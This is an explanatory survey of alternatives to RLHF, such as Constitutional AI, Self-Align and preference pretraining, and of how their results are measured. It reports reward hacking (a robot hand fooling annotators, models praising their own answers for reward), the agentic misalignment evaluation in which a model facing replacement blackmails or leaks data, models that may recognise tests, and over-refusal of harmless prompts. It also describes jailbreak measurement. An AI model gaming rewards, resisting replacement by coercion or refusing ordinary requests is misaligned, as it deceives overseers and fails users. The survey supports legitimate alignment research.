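# Self-alignment and pretraining with human preferences as alternatives to RLHF: claims and evidence

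## What is RLHF, and what do the alternatives change?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers people prefer. Annotators compare the model's responses to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to give responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for its InstructGPT models in 2022. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the main strategy for fine-tuning large language models before release.

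Two families of alternatives have developed alongside RLHF, each changing a different part of training. In self-alignment, the model generates or judges its own training data, guided by written principles. In pretraining with human feedback (PHF), developers attach preference scores to the text from which the model first learns language, before training it as an assistant.

### The stages of training

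A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. During pretraining it works through an enormous corpus, mostly web pages, and each update raises the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The next-token prediction loss used in pretraining does not distinguish text worth imitating from text that merely occurs often. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not consistently answer questions or decline requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, starts from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions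 helpfully and safely.

The next stage is midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training in which developers mix specialised material, such as code, mathematics or instructions, into the general text. Developers keep the same loss as in pretraining and change only the documents.

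Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and continues with training on preferences or rewards.

The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of building an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining used 100 billion, and a third stage used another 50 to 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle. For the 32-billion-parameter version, these stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. Post-training's share of computation can be far smaller. In OLMo 2, the previous generation, it was between 0.32% and 0.52%, according to figures in *mSFT* (2026). Post-training can still have a large effect. For example, annotators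 preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

### How RLHF turns comparisons into training

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They wrote example responses for the SFT stage, which used about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of a further set of prompts, about 33,000 in all. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and the pairs train the reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. For a pair in which the annotator preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

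$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first response. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons.

For example, a user asks how to remove a wine stain. Response A explains a method that works, response B suggests buying a new shirt, and the annotator picks A. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the predicted probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and the update would push much harder to raise A's score relative to B's. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores would not change it.

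The reward model then stands in for the annotators. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, written $\pi_\theta$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The KL divergence averages, over the new model's own responses, the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is now 20 times as probable as before receives a penalty of about 0.3, so response A would score 1.2 after the penalty rather than 1.5. Without the penalty, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores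 well.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives its method, DPO, from the same objective. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. It replaces $r(x,y)$ in the pairwise loss with $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, so the comparisons train the language model directly.

RLHF is now one part of post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one component alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Olmo 3's post-training uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A 2022 paper and a 2026 paper that both claim to beat "standard fine-tuning" may therefore be comparing against quite different methods.

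### Why look for alternatives

The most practical complaint is about collecting labels. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that good comparisons are still expensive and slow to collect in large numbers. With a fixed budget, developers have to choose what to leave out. For example, long conversations take longer to judge, so Casper and colleagues expect RLHF to work less well on them.

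The labels are also inconsistent. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, where random choice between two options would give 50%. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates from 63% to 77% across three projects. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from different views of what a good answer is. The usual reward model treats both as noise, which in effect favors the majority's view. A language model applying one written document may well be more consistent, but it may also make the same mistake in every comparison, which annotators with different blind spots would not.

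A second complaint is that models can game the reward. The reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good for them, and people miss things. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. In another experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between an object and the viewer instead of grasping the object, because the annotators could not tell the difference. Casper and colleagues class this problem as fundamental, meaning that no improvement within RLHF would fully remove it.

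The alternatives also rely on imperfect stand-ins for human judgement, such as a classifier that scores web text or a model that grades its own answers. The methods differ in how strongly training exploits the scorer's flaws. Reinforcement learning searches for new text that scores well, which can include text that scores well only because of those flaws. Scoring existing web pages involves no such search.

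The last worry is that training this late may change how a model responds without changing much underneath, so that a clever prompt or a little more fine-tuning brings the old behaviour back. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, finds evidence compatible with this in selected models, but no evidence establishing that post-training affects only style.

### Two questions that sort the methods

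The complaint about labels concerns who supplies the judgement in RLHF, and the complaint about superficial training is a separate one about when training begins to use it.

Self-alignment changes the source of the judgements used in training. These can come from people, from a classifier, or from the model itself following written principles. When the model does the judging, developers keep the usual order of training but replace most of the annotators. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of 2022. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies the general idea as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. People still influence the model, but they do so by writing one document of principles instead of making tens of thousands of small decisions.

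Preference-based pretraining changes when preferences are applied. In conditional training, its best-known form, each piece of text is labeled good or bad from the start of training. This timing limits who can do the labeling. One person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 34,000 years to read Olmo 3's pretraining text once, so an automatic scorer has to label it, even if human preferences shaped that scorer.

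| Method | Who supplies the judgement | When it enters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People, through a reward model | Post-training |
| DPO | Usually people, through comparisons | Post-training |
| Constitutional AI and other self-alignment | The model, under written principles | Post-training |
| Conditional training and other PHF | A classifier or reward model | Pretraining |
| Alignment pretraining | A language model that writes documents about AI behaving well | Pretraining or midtraining |
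| Model spec midtraining | A language model that writes documents about a model spec | Midtraining, followed by SFT |

The last two rows change both features at once. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) inserted synthetic documents about AI systems into pretraining and midtraining. Before any fine-tuning on example conversations, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) trained base models on generated documents that discuss a model spec, a text stating how a model should behave and why. The word "self" is sometimes loose in this work, since the model that writes the documents may differ from the one that learns from them. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), however, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and revised conversations used to train experimental versions of Claude Sonnet 4.

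Moving the judgement earlier in training is not necessarily better. Liu and colleagues found that when specialised data enters training often matters more than how much of it there is, but they studied code and mathematics, in models of at most a billion parameters. Whether the same is true of values is an empirical question.

### How researchers measure the results

Most of the claims made for these methods rest on four measures.

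Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attacks that obtain a harmful answer. Researchers often measure it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. Studies calculate the rate in different ways. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides the number of violating responses by the number of all responses under attack, and reports the result alongside the rate of unsafe answers without an attack. Many other studies count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, that is 98%.

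In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack had 392 tries at each request, while the second had one. They also got a success rate of 83% without any attack, by asking Llama 2 7B Chat the same plain harmful questions 50 times each at a setting that makes its output very random.

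The choice of judge matters just as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only searched for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 only translated the request.

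Using the same judge for two models does not fully solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two models each give in to half of the attacks, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Because the judge's errors overstate one model's rate and understate the other's, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This matters for the methods in the table because several of them change how a model refuses as well as how often. Keyword matching counts a model as broken if it objects without using a phrase on the list. Even with careful judging, a low rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

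A model can also reach a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything, so evaluations should also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, typically those that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. The usual test is *OR-Bench* (2024), with 80,000 such prompts and a harder subset of 1,000. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared two defences that were about equally good at stopping harmful answers. On the hard subset, one refused almost every harmless prompt and the other refused 66%, compared with 53% for the model with no defence. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, since *OR-Bench* chose the hard prompts because well-known models tend to refuse them. *OR-Bench* also acknowledges that it treats refusal as a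 yes-or-no matter, although a model can answer part of a request or steer it somewhere safer.

The alignment tax is the capability or helpfulness that a model loses through alignment. Ouyang and colleagues used the term when RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes the tax as a subtraction,

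$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}$ the model after it. The answer depends on which tests go into $\Phi$. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that safety training made reasoning models worse at reasoning, a loss that a test of general knowledge might not reveal. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against the opposite error of assuming that some loss is unavoidable. For preference-based pretraining the subtraction has a further difficulty: there is no "before". Researchers have to train a second model from scratch on the same text without the intervention, which is expensive, and a paper that skips this step has not measured the tax.

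The agentic misalignment evaluation, which Lynch and colleagues published in 2025, tests what a model does when it can act, whereas the first three measures mostly concern what it writes in reply to a request. The model plays an email agent at a fictional company. It learns from messages that it may soon be replaced, and discovers that it could prevent this by doing harm. In the best-known scenario, the manager about to wipe the system is having an affair, and the agent can blackmail him. In other versions, it can leak company data, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The evaluation reports the share of runs in which the model acts harmfully.

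A high rate shows that a model will do such things under pressure. A low rate is harder to interpret, partly because developers can train a model for the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios similar to these, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) raises the possibility that training on documents about AI safety could make a model better at spotting evaluations rather than better behaved. In OpenAI's experiments, an adapted blackmail scenario revealed differences between models that most of the other conversational tests did not, so a conclusion drawn from blackmail alone would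 have been misleading.

The scenarios also cover only conflicts between the agent and the company that employs it. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) objects that this leaves out the agent that breaks the law by faithfully serving its company. A model could score perfectly on the office scenarios and still help its employer cover up a fraud.

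## How can a model be trained on a short list of written principles?

Training needs examples to imitate or comparisons to score, so a method that starts from written principles has to turn them into one or the other. Two early self-alignment methods do this differently. In Constitutional AI (2022), a model answers first and then corrects its answer against a principle. In Self-Align (2023), a model reads all the principles before it answers. Much of the later work builds on these two methods.

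### Constitutional AI: answer, critique, revise

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF on human judgements of helpfulness alone. This assistant, whose largest version had 52 billion parameters, tended to help with harmful requests as readily as with harmless ones. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these, and a pretrained model generated the rest.

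In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. In its critique, the model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be a crime. The researchers next instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the revised answer advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. They then delete the first answer, the critique and both instructions. The remaining question and revised answer form an ordinary SFT example.

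A principle at this stage is a pair of instructions, one to critique an answer and one to revise it. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 pairs, many of them similar. Some cover harm in general, while others cover misogyny, criminal advice or suitability for young children. The model revised each answer four times, using a randomly chosen pair each time. It sometimes wrote a revision when the prompt called for a critique, so the researchers put worked examples in the prompt.

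For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers started again from a pretrained model and trained it on the revisions from all four rounds. To keep the model helpful, they also trained it on the original assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts written by people.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later rounds changed little. When a user asked how to shoplift without getting caught, the first revision replaced the tips with a warning and a suggestion to try food banks. By the fourth round, the critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing suggested that the user was a child. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models did almost as well when they revised without a critique, but critiques helped smaller models.

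Adding more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores of the revised answers either. Together with the weak critiques, this suggests that much of the improvement came from a general request to be less harmful, and that the detailed wording mattered less. However, the scores came from a reward model trained on people's general judgements of harm, so they might not reflect whether an answer followed a particular principle.

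Several projects change the critique step. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) has the model first reason about its answer and decide whether to revise it, which avoids rewriting an answer that is already good. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critique must list the required changes, and the revision may use only that list. *Statutory AI* (2026) takes its principles from a penal code. It uses articles chosen by hand for each category of harmful request, so it has no articles to apply when a request fits no category.

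### AI comparisons and reinforcement learning

The second half of Constitutional AI follows the RLHF procedure, except that a language model compares the answers for harmlessness. The model from the SFT step writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, normally a pretrained model with no assistant training, receives the conversation, the two answers labelled A and B, and one of 16 principles written for comparisons. Under one of these principles, the feedback model should choose the less harmful answer, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.

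The researchers do not ask for a verdict. They read off the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token, and rescale them to add up to one. If the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, the label for A becomes 0.75. With such a label $q$, the reward model's loss for the pair is

$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B).$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=q$. For $q=0.75$, the best gap between the two scores is about 1.1. With a label of exactly 1, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with these graded labels than with labels of only 0 or 1.

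The researchers also tried having the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing. The reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, which drove the probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores below about 0.41. Without this limit, reinforcement learning produced more extreme responses.

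The phrase "without human feedback" applies only to the harmlessness labels. The reward model was trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons by the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons by people, so people supplied about 43% of the total. The original assistant had also been trained on human judgements of helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples and nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues expected that developers could do without the human helpfulness labels too, but did not test this.

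### The comparison with RLHF

Crowdworkers tested the models by chatting with two at a time and choosing the better answer to each message. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of comparisons.

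One RLHF baseline was trained on human labels for helpfulness alone, and the other on labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with critique and revision, the Constitutional AI model was less helpful than either baseline. It was more harmless than the helpfulness-only baseline but less harmless than the other. Reinforcement learning then made it more harmless than both, including when compared at the same level of helpfulness. The version with written reasoning was slightly more harmless still, but slightly less helpful. The lead over RLHF therefore came from the reinforcement learning stage.

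All the reinforcement learning runs in this comparison used the same prompts and training settings, but the RLHF baseline was trained and tested on different definitions of a good answer. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, it asked workers only to judge harm. A flat refusal is harmless, so the RLHF model learned to refuse flatly. For the new test, the researchers told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. They acknowledge the mismatch and suspect that it explains why the RLHF model's harmlessness score fell late in training.

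Other evidence in the paper suggests that much of the difference was in evasiveness. The researchers trained a model on human harm ratings from 0 to 4 and used it to score answers to 64 hand-picked prompts. On this score, both the RLHF model with harmlessness labels and the Constitutional AI models became steadily less harmful during training. Bai and colleagues compared sample answers and describe the Constitutional AI model with written reasoning as similarly harmless to the RLHF model but much less evasive. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the RLHF model replied that it could not respond, while the Constitutional AI model explained racial disparities in policing, sentencing and access to lawyers.

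The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI comparisons can train a model to explain its refusals without making it more harmful than RLHF would. It is weaker evidence on whether AI labels are better than human labels, because the researchers did not collect new human comparisons under the instruction that favoured explanation and train a baseline on them.

With too much training on the AI labels, the model answered harmful prompts too harshly or added stock reassurance that the user was valued and cared for. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and judged from samples that this helped. Fixing the same problem in RLHF would probably have required new instructions for annotators and a new round of labels.

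None of these results measures how often attacks succeed. The harmlessness conversations resembled those used in training, and Bai and colleagues list resistance to determined attacks as a problem still to solve.

### Self-Align: reading the principles first

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid starting from an assistant that already depended on human feedback. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, they applied their method, Self-Align, to LLaMA-65B, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, and called the result Dromedary. Self-Align has four stages, and the question "What is the weather like in New York today?" can illustrate each of them.

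Self-Align generates its training questions by building on Self-Instruct, a 2022 method in which a model expands a small set of tasks. People write 175 examples, the model writes new tasks in the same style, a filter removes poor or repetitive ones, and the rest join the pool for the next round. Sun and colleagues added 20 types of question that a language model tends to get wrong, including those that require legal expertise or knowledge of the future. Each type came with a sample question, such as one about the weather in New York for real-time information. The model then suggested new topics for each type and wrote questions about them. It produced 267,597 prompts with ordinary Self-Instruct and 99,121 with the added types.

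For each question, the base model received a long prompt containing 16 principles and five worked examples. The principles cover ethics and practices such as admitting ignorance, reasoning step by step and taking care with numbers. In the examples, the assistant writes "internal thoughts" that name the relevant rules before it replies. In one example, the user asks about the weather without naming a city. In its thoughts, the assistant notes that the question needs current information and cites the rules on helpfulness, candour and being a static model. It then replies that it has no weather sensors and suggests a forecast website.

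The worked examples give the base model a pattern to continue. When the New York question follows them, the model should write its own thoughts, choose some rules and produce a similar reply. The researchers filtered out low-quality answers and kept 258,878 question-answer pairs.

Next, Sun and colleagues deleted the principles, the examples and the internal thoughts, leaving a short description of a helpful, ethical and reliable assistant. They trained the original base model to go straight from the question to the answer. They call this step "principle engraving". The model should now respond to the New York question directly by stating that it has no live weather data.

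The resulting model was often too brief, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia passages without addressing the question. The long prompt probably contributed to the brevity, because it took up about 1,800 tokens and the researchers had therefore capped each answer at 256. To correct both faults, they prompted the trained model to write long, detailed answers and collected 358,777 of them. They then trained the base model again on these answers, leaving the request for length out of the training data.

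After all four stages, Dromedary still failed the example. When asked about the weather in New York today, it gave the city's population and land area, possibly because one of its principles is to recite related paragraphs when a question concerns something on Wikipedia. It also failed when asked about Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author. One of the five worked examples had asked who Sun was, and in the sample answer the assistant admitted that it did not know. The final Dromedary invented a professor in California, born in 1966. The second stage's prompt had demonstrated how to handle both kinds of question, but the trained model did not reliably do so.

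### How well did Dromedary do?

Sun and colleagues relied mainly on two public tests. In the HHH evaluation, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a model chooses the better of two prewritten answers. In the written part of TruthfulQA, a model answers questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained scoring models judge whether each answer is both true and informative.

| Model | HHH, harmlessness | HHH, overall | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative |
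|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (base model) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Alpaca-65B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Dromedary, before training for longer answers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Dromedary, final | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.87 | not reported |
| Vicuna-13B | not reported | not reported | 0.84 |

Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples with answers from OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003, is the fairest comparison in the table. Sun and colleagues trained their own 65-billion-parameter copy using much the same technique as for Dromedary, so the two models differ mainly in their data. Dromedary beat Alpaca by 15 percentage points on harmlessness, but each category has only about 50 questions, so that lead is seven or eight questions. ChatGPT's lead over Dromedary is about two questions. The test also measures only whether a model can recognise the less harmful answer, not what it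 would write.

Vicuna, trained on about 70,000 user-shared ChatGPT conversations, did far better than Dromedary on TruthfulQA with a fifth as many parameters. On this test, copying an assistant that already worked well was more effective than building one from principles. Sun and colleagues would reply that Vicuna depends indirectly on the human feedback used to train ChatGPT, a dependence they wanted to avoid.

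Training for longer answers had mixed effects. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 0.57 to 0.61, but the share of truthful answers fell from 0.74 to 0.72. The overall HHH score also fell, mostly because the "other" category dropped from 0.88 to 0.81. Sun and colleagues call this loss the "verbose tax", after the alignment tax, and leave its cause open. A later version, Dromedary-2, did better without this stage. It used a base model that accepted a longer prompt, and worked examples with fuller answers. This fits the idea that the short answers came partly from lack of space in the prompt.

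When GPT-4 judged answers to a set of open-ended questions, the final Dromedary model beat Text-Davinci-003 and Alpaca but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. For the main version of this test, the researchers put two sample conversations in Dromedary's prompt to improve its answers.

The paper includes no human evaluation, which Sun and colleagues left to future work. It also has no jailbreak test, only a selection of answers to plainly harmful or sensitive questions. It does not measure over-refusal, although one sample suggests a problem. When the question was why it is important to eat socks after meditating, Dromedary's reply was that it was unable to answer, with a recommendation to try the local library. Text-Davinci-003's reply was that there were no known benefits.

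The researchers did not train Dromedary's base model, LLaMA-65B, with RLHF for comparison. ChatGPT and Text-Davinci-003 differ from Dromedary in their base models as well as their alignment. The results show that a base model can become a much better assistant with very little human labelling, but not whether RLHF would have worked better on the same model.

Dromedary did use little human labelling. The "fewer than 300 lines" consist of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. The count leaves out 910 question-and-answer pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, that taught Dromedary to identify itself. Even with those included, the total is far smaller than the 135,296 human comparisons in Constitutional AI.

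### Starting from a base model or from an assistant

Self-Align starts from a base model, whereas Constitutional AI starts from a model trained with RLHF. Constitutional AI's critique and revision steps require a model that follows instructions, though Bai and colleagues note that any model trained to do so would work. Self-Align needs only a model that can continue a pattern, so it uses five worked examples in place of earlier training.

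The starting point also affects what the principles have to cover. Constitutional AI could devote nearly all its principles to harm, because human labels had already taught the assistant to be helpful. Self-Align's principles had to teach both helpfulness and harmlessness. In answering ordinary prompts, the model often applied its rules on reasoning, working step by step and creativity. On questions designed to expose weaknesses, it made more use of the rules on reciting knowledge and presenting both sides of a controversy.

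Constitutional AI can use a much longer list of principles than Self-Align because it applies them one at a time, while Self-Align has to fit them all into the prompt. But Self-Align lets the model choose the principles that suit a question, while Constitutional AI picks them at random. For a question about shoplifting, for example, it picked a principle about suitability for children.

Self-Align also has no reinforcement learning stage, which makes it simpler and keeps the model from learning to exploit a reward model's flaws. But reinforcement learning put Constitutional AI ahead of its RLHF baselines. Sun and colleagues suggested adding both self-critique and reinforcement learning to Dromedary, and later used reinforcement learning in a follow-up called SALMON.

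### Why training on prompted answers can beat the prompt

Self-Align trains a model on answers that the same model gave with a better prompt. This is a form of context distillation, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced as a way to keep the effect of a prompt without the cost of processing it every time. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, the loss is

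$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Training with this loss makes a model more likely to write what it would have written after reading the rules, whereas training on the text of the rules makes it more likely to write lists of rules.

Sun and colleagues report that the trained model outperformed the base model with the full prompt. The training loss can't explain this improvement, because the loss reaches zero only when the trained model without the prompt behaves exactly like the base model with it, including making the same mistakes.

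Filtering is one likely reason the trained model improved on the prompted model. Self-Align kept answers to only about 71% of its generated prompts, so the trained model learned from answers that were better than the prompted model's average. The sampling settings may also have helped. The researchers generated the second-stage answers at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens, but by default tested the models at 0.7. If the better of two tokens has a probability of 0.8 at a temperature of 1, the model picks it 94% of the time at 0.5, compared with 88% at 0.7. Training on the 0.5 samples builds this stronger preference for likely tokens into the model.

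Sun and colleagues suggest generalisation as the explanation. All the training examples adjust the same parameters, so behaviour learned from questions the prompted model answered well can carry over to questions it answered badly. The prompted model has to apply 1,800 tokens of rules and examples afresh to each question.

An earlier paper, *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022), described the prompted model's performance as generally an upper limit on the trained model's, which made an improvement look unusual. On ten language tasks, a model scored 43.4 with instructions and 9.0 without them, and training on the prompted answers raised the score without instructions to 34.7. Eight-digit addition was a slight exception. A small model got 93% of sums right when it wrote out its working, and 95% after training to give the answer directly.

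More recent models regularly perform better after context distillation than they do with the prompt. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three models on medical questions and on judging whether statements broke safety standards. Ordinary context distillation beat prompting in all six cases, by 1.9 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 30.7% on the safety task without a prompt, 69.5% with one, and 83.3% after distillation. Ye and colleagues suggest that similar gains in their maths and game experiments came partly from the training questions, which the prompted model never had. The safety task involves classifying other people's statements, however, so the gain does not show that the models themselves became safer.

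Ye and colleagues also tested a newer version of the method. The model in training writes an answer without the prompt, and a teacher given the prompt then scores each token, so training corrects the model's own mistakes. The newer version beat ordinary distillation in five of the six cases and did less damage to other abilities. After training on the safety prompt, accuracy on medical questions was about four points higher than with ordinary distillation.

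Training worked better when the teacher stayed fixed. Accuracy on a puzzle game was 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% when the teacher was the model being trained and changed along with it. Self-Align avoids this problem because it generates all the answers for a stage before training on them.

A model may score better after distillation without having absorbed what the prompt said. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics by giving the teacher solutions to the wrong problems. The trained models still improved substantially, and in some settings they did better than models whose teacher had seen the correct solutions. Dromedary's improvement might likewise come from a general habit of answering carefully in the style of the five examples, rather than from the 16 principles. Sun and colleagues proposed experiments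 that would add and remove individual principles, but did not run them. Training a second model with irrelevant principles would test this more directly.

Restoring the original prompt after distillation can also reduce accuracy. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested this in 14 set-ups, covering system prompts, text games and mathematics. Accuracy fell in eight of them, and the prompt often turned correct answers into wrong ones. A developer who trains a model on principles and also includes them in its prompt as an extra safeguard should therefore test the combination before relying on it.

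## Can a model write its own training tasks and grade its own answers?

Constitutional AI and Self-Align still relied on people for part of the work. Constitutional AI used its principles only to produce training data, so neither the reward model nor the finished assistant received them as input. Later methods gave the principles to the reward model, and then to the assistant. By October 2026, one project had a model write its own training tasks, answer them and grade the answers.

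### A reward model that reads the principles

An ordinary reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score. To change what it rewards, developers must collect new comparisons and retrain it. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) added a third input, a short list of principles $P$, so the score becomes $r(x,y,P)$. They used this "instructable" reward model to train Dromedary-2 from Meta's Llama 2 70B base model.

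The model being trained wrote two responses to each of about 9,800 prompts, then chose between them under one principle at a time. The researchers measured the strength of each preference as the difference between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B". They averaged this difference over both orders of the responses, because language models often favour an option for its position.

For each prompt, they then drew a random set of principles and replaced some with their opposites. The opposite of the concision principle, for instance, is that the response should avoid addressing the task. They took the label from the principle with the largest preference gap.

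For example, suppose a user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog barking. Response A briefly suggests a sedative, and response B suggests, at greater length, talking to the neighbour. The model favours A by 0.6 on concision and B by 2.0 on ethics. B wins if the set contains both principles, because the gap on ethics is larger, but A wins if the set contains the opposite of the ethics principle. Since either response can win, the reward model has to use the principles to predict the winner.

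Developers can therefore change the reward during reinforcement learning without new labels. Sun and colleagues noticed three habits that earned high scores without improving the answers. The model gave general advice instead of a solution, praised its own answers, and added needless lessons after solving maths problems. The researchers wrote a principle against each habit and added these principles to the reward model's input. In RLHF, the usual remedy is to collect new comparisons of the model's latest answers, which Meta did weekly for Llama 2-Chat.

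To test the rule against self-praise, the researchers took pairs of responses that people had already compared and added a sentence of self-praise to one response in each pair. Under ordinary helpfulness principles, the reward model matched people's preferences on only 17.3% of these pairs, usually preferring the response with the praise. Adding the new rule raised this to 89.8%. A conventional reward model scored 56.3%, so the instructable model was easier to fool until someone noticed the problem and wrote a rule against it.

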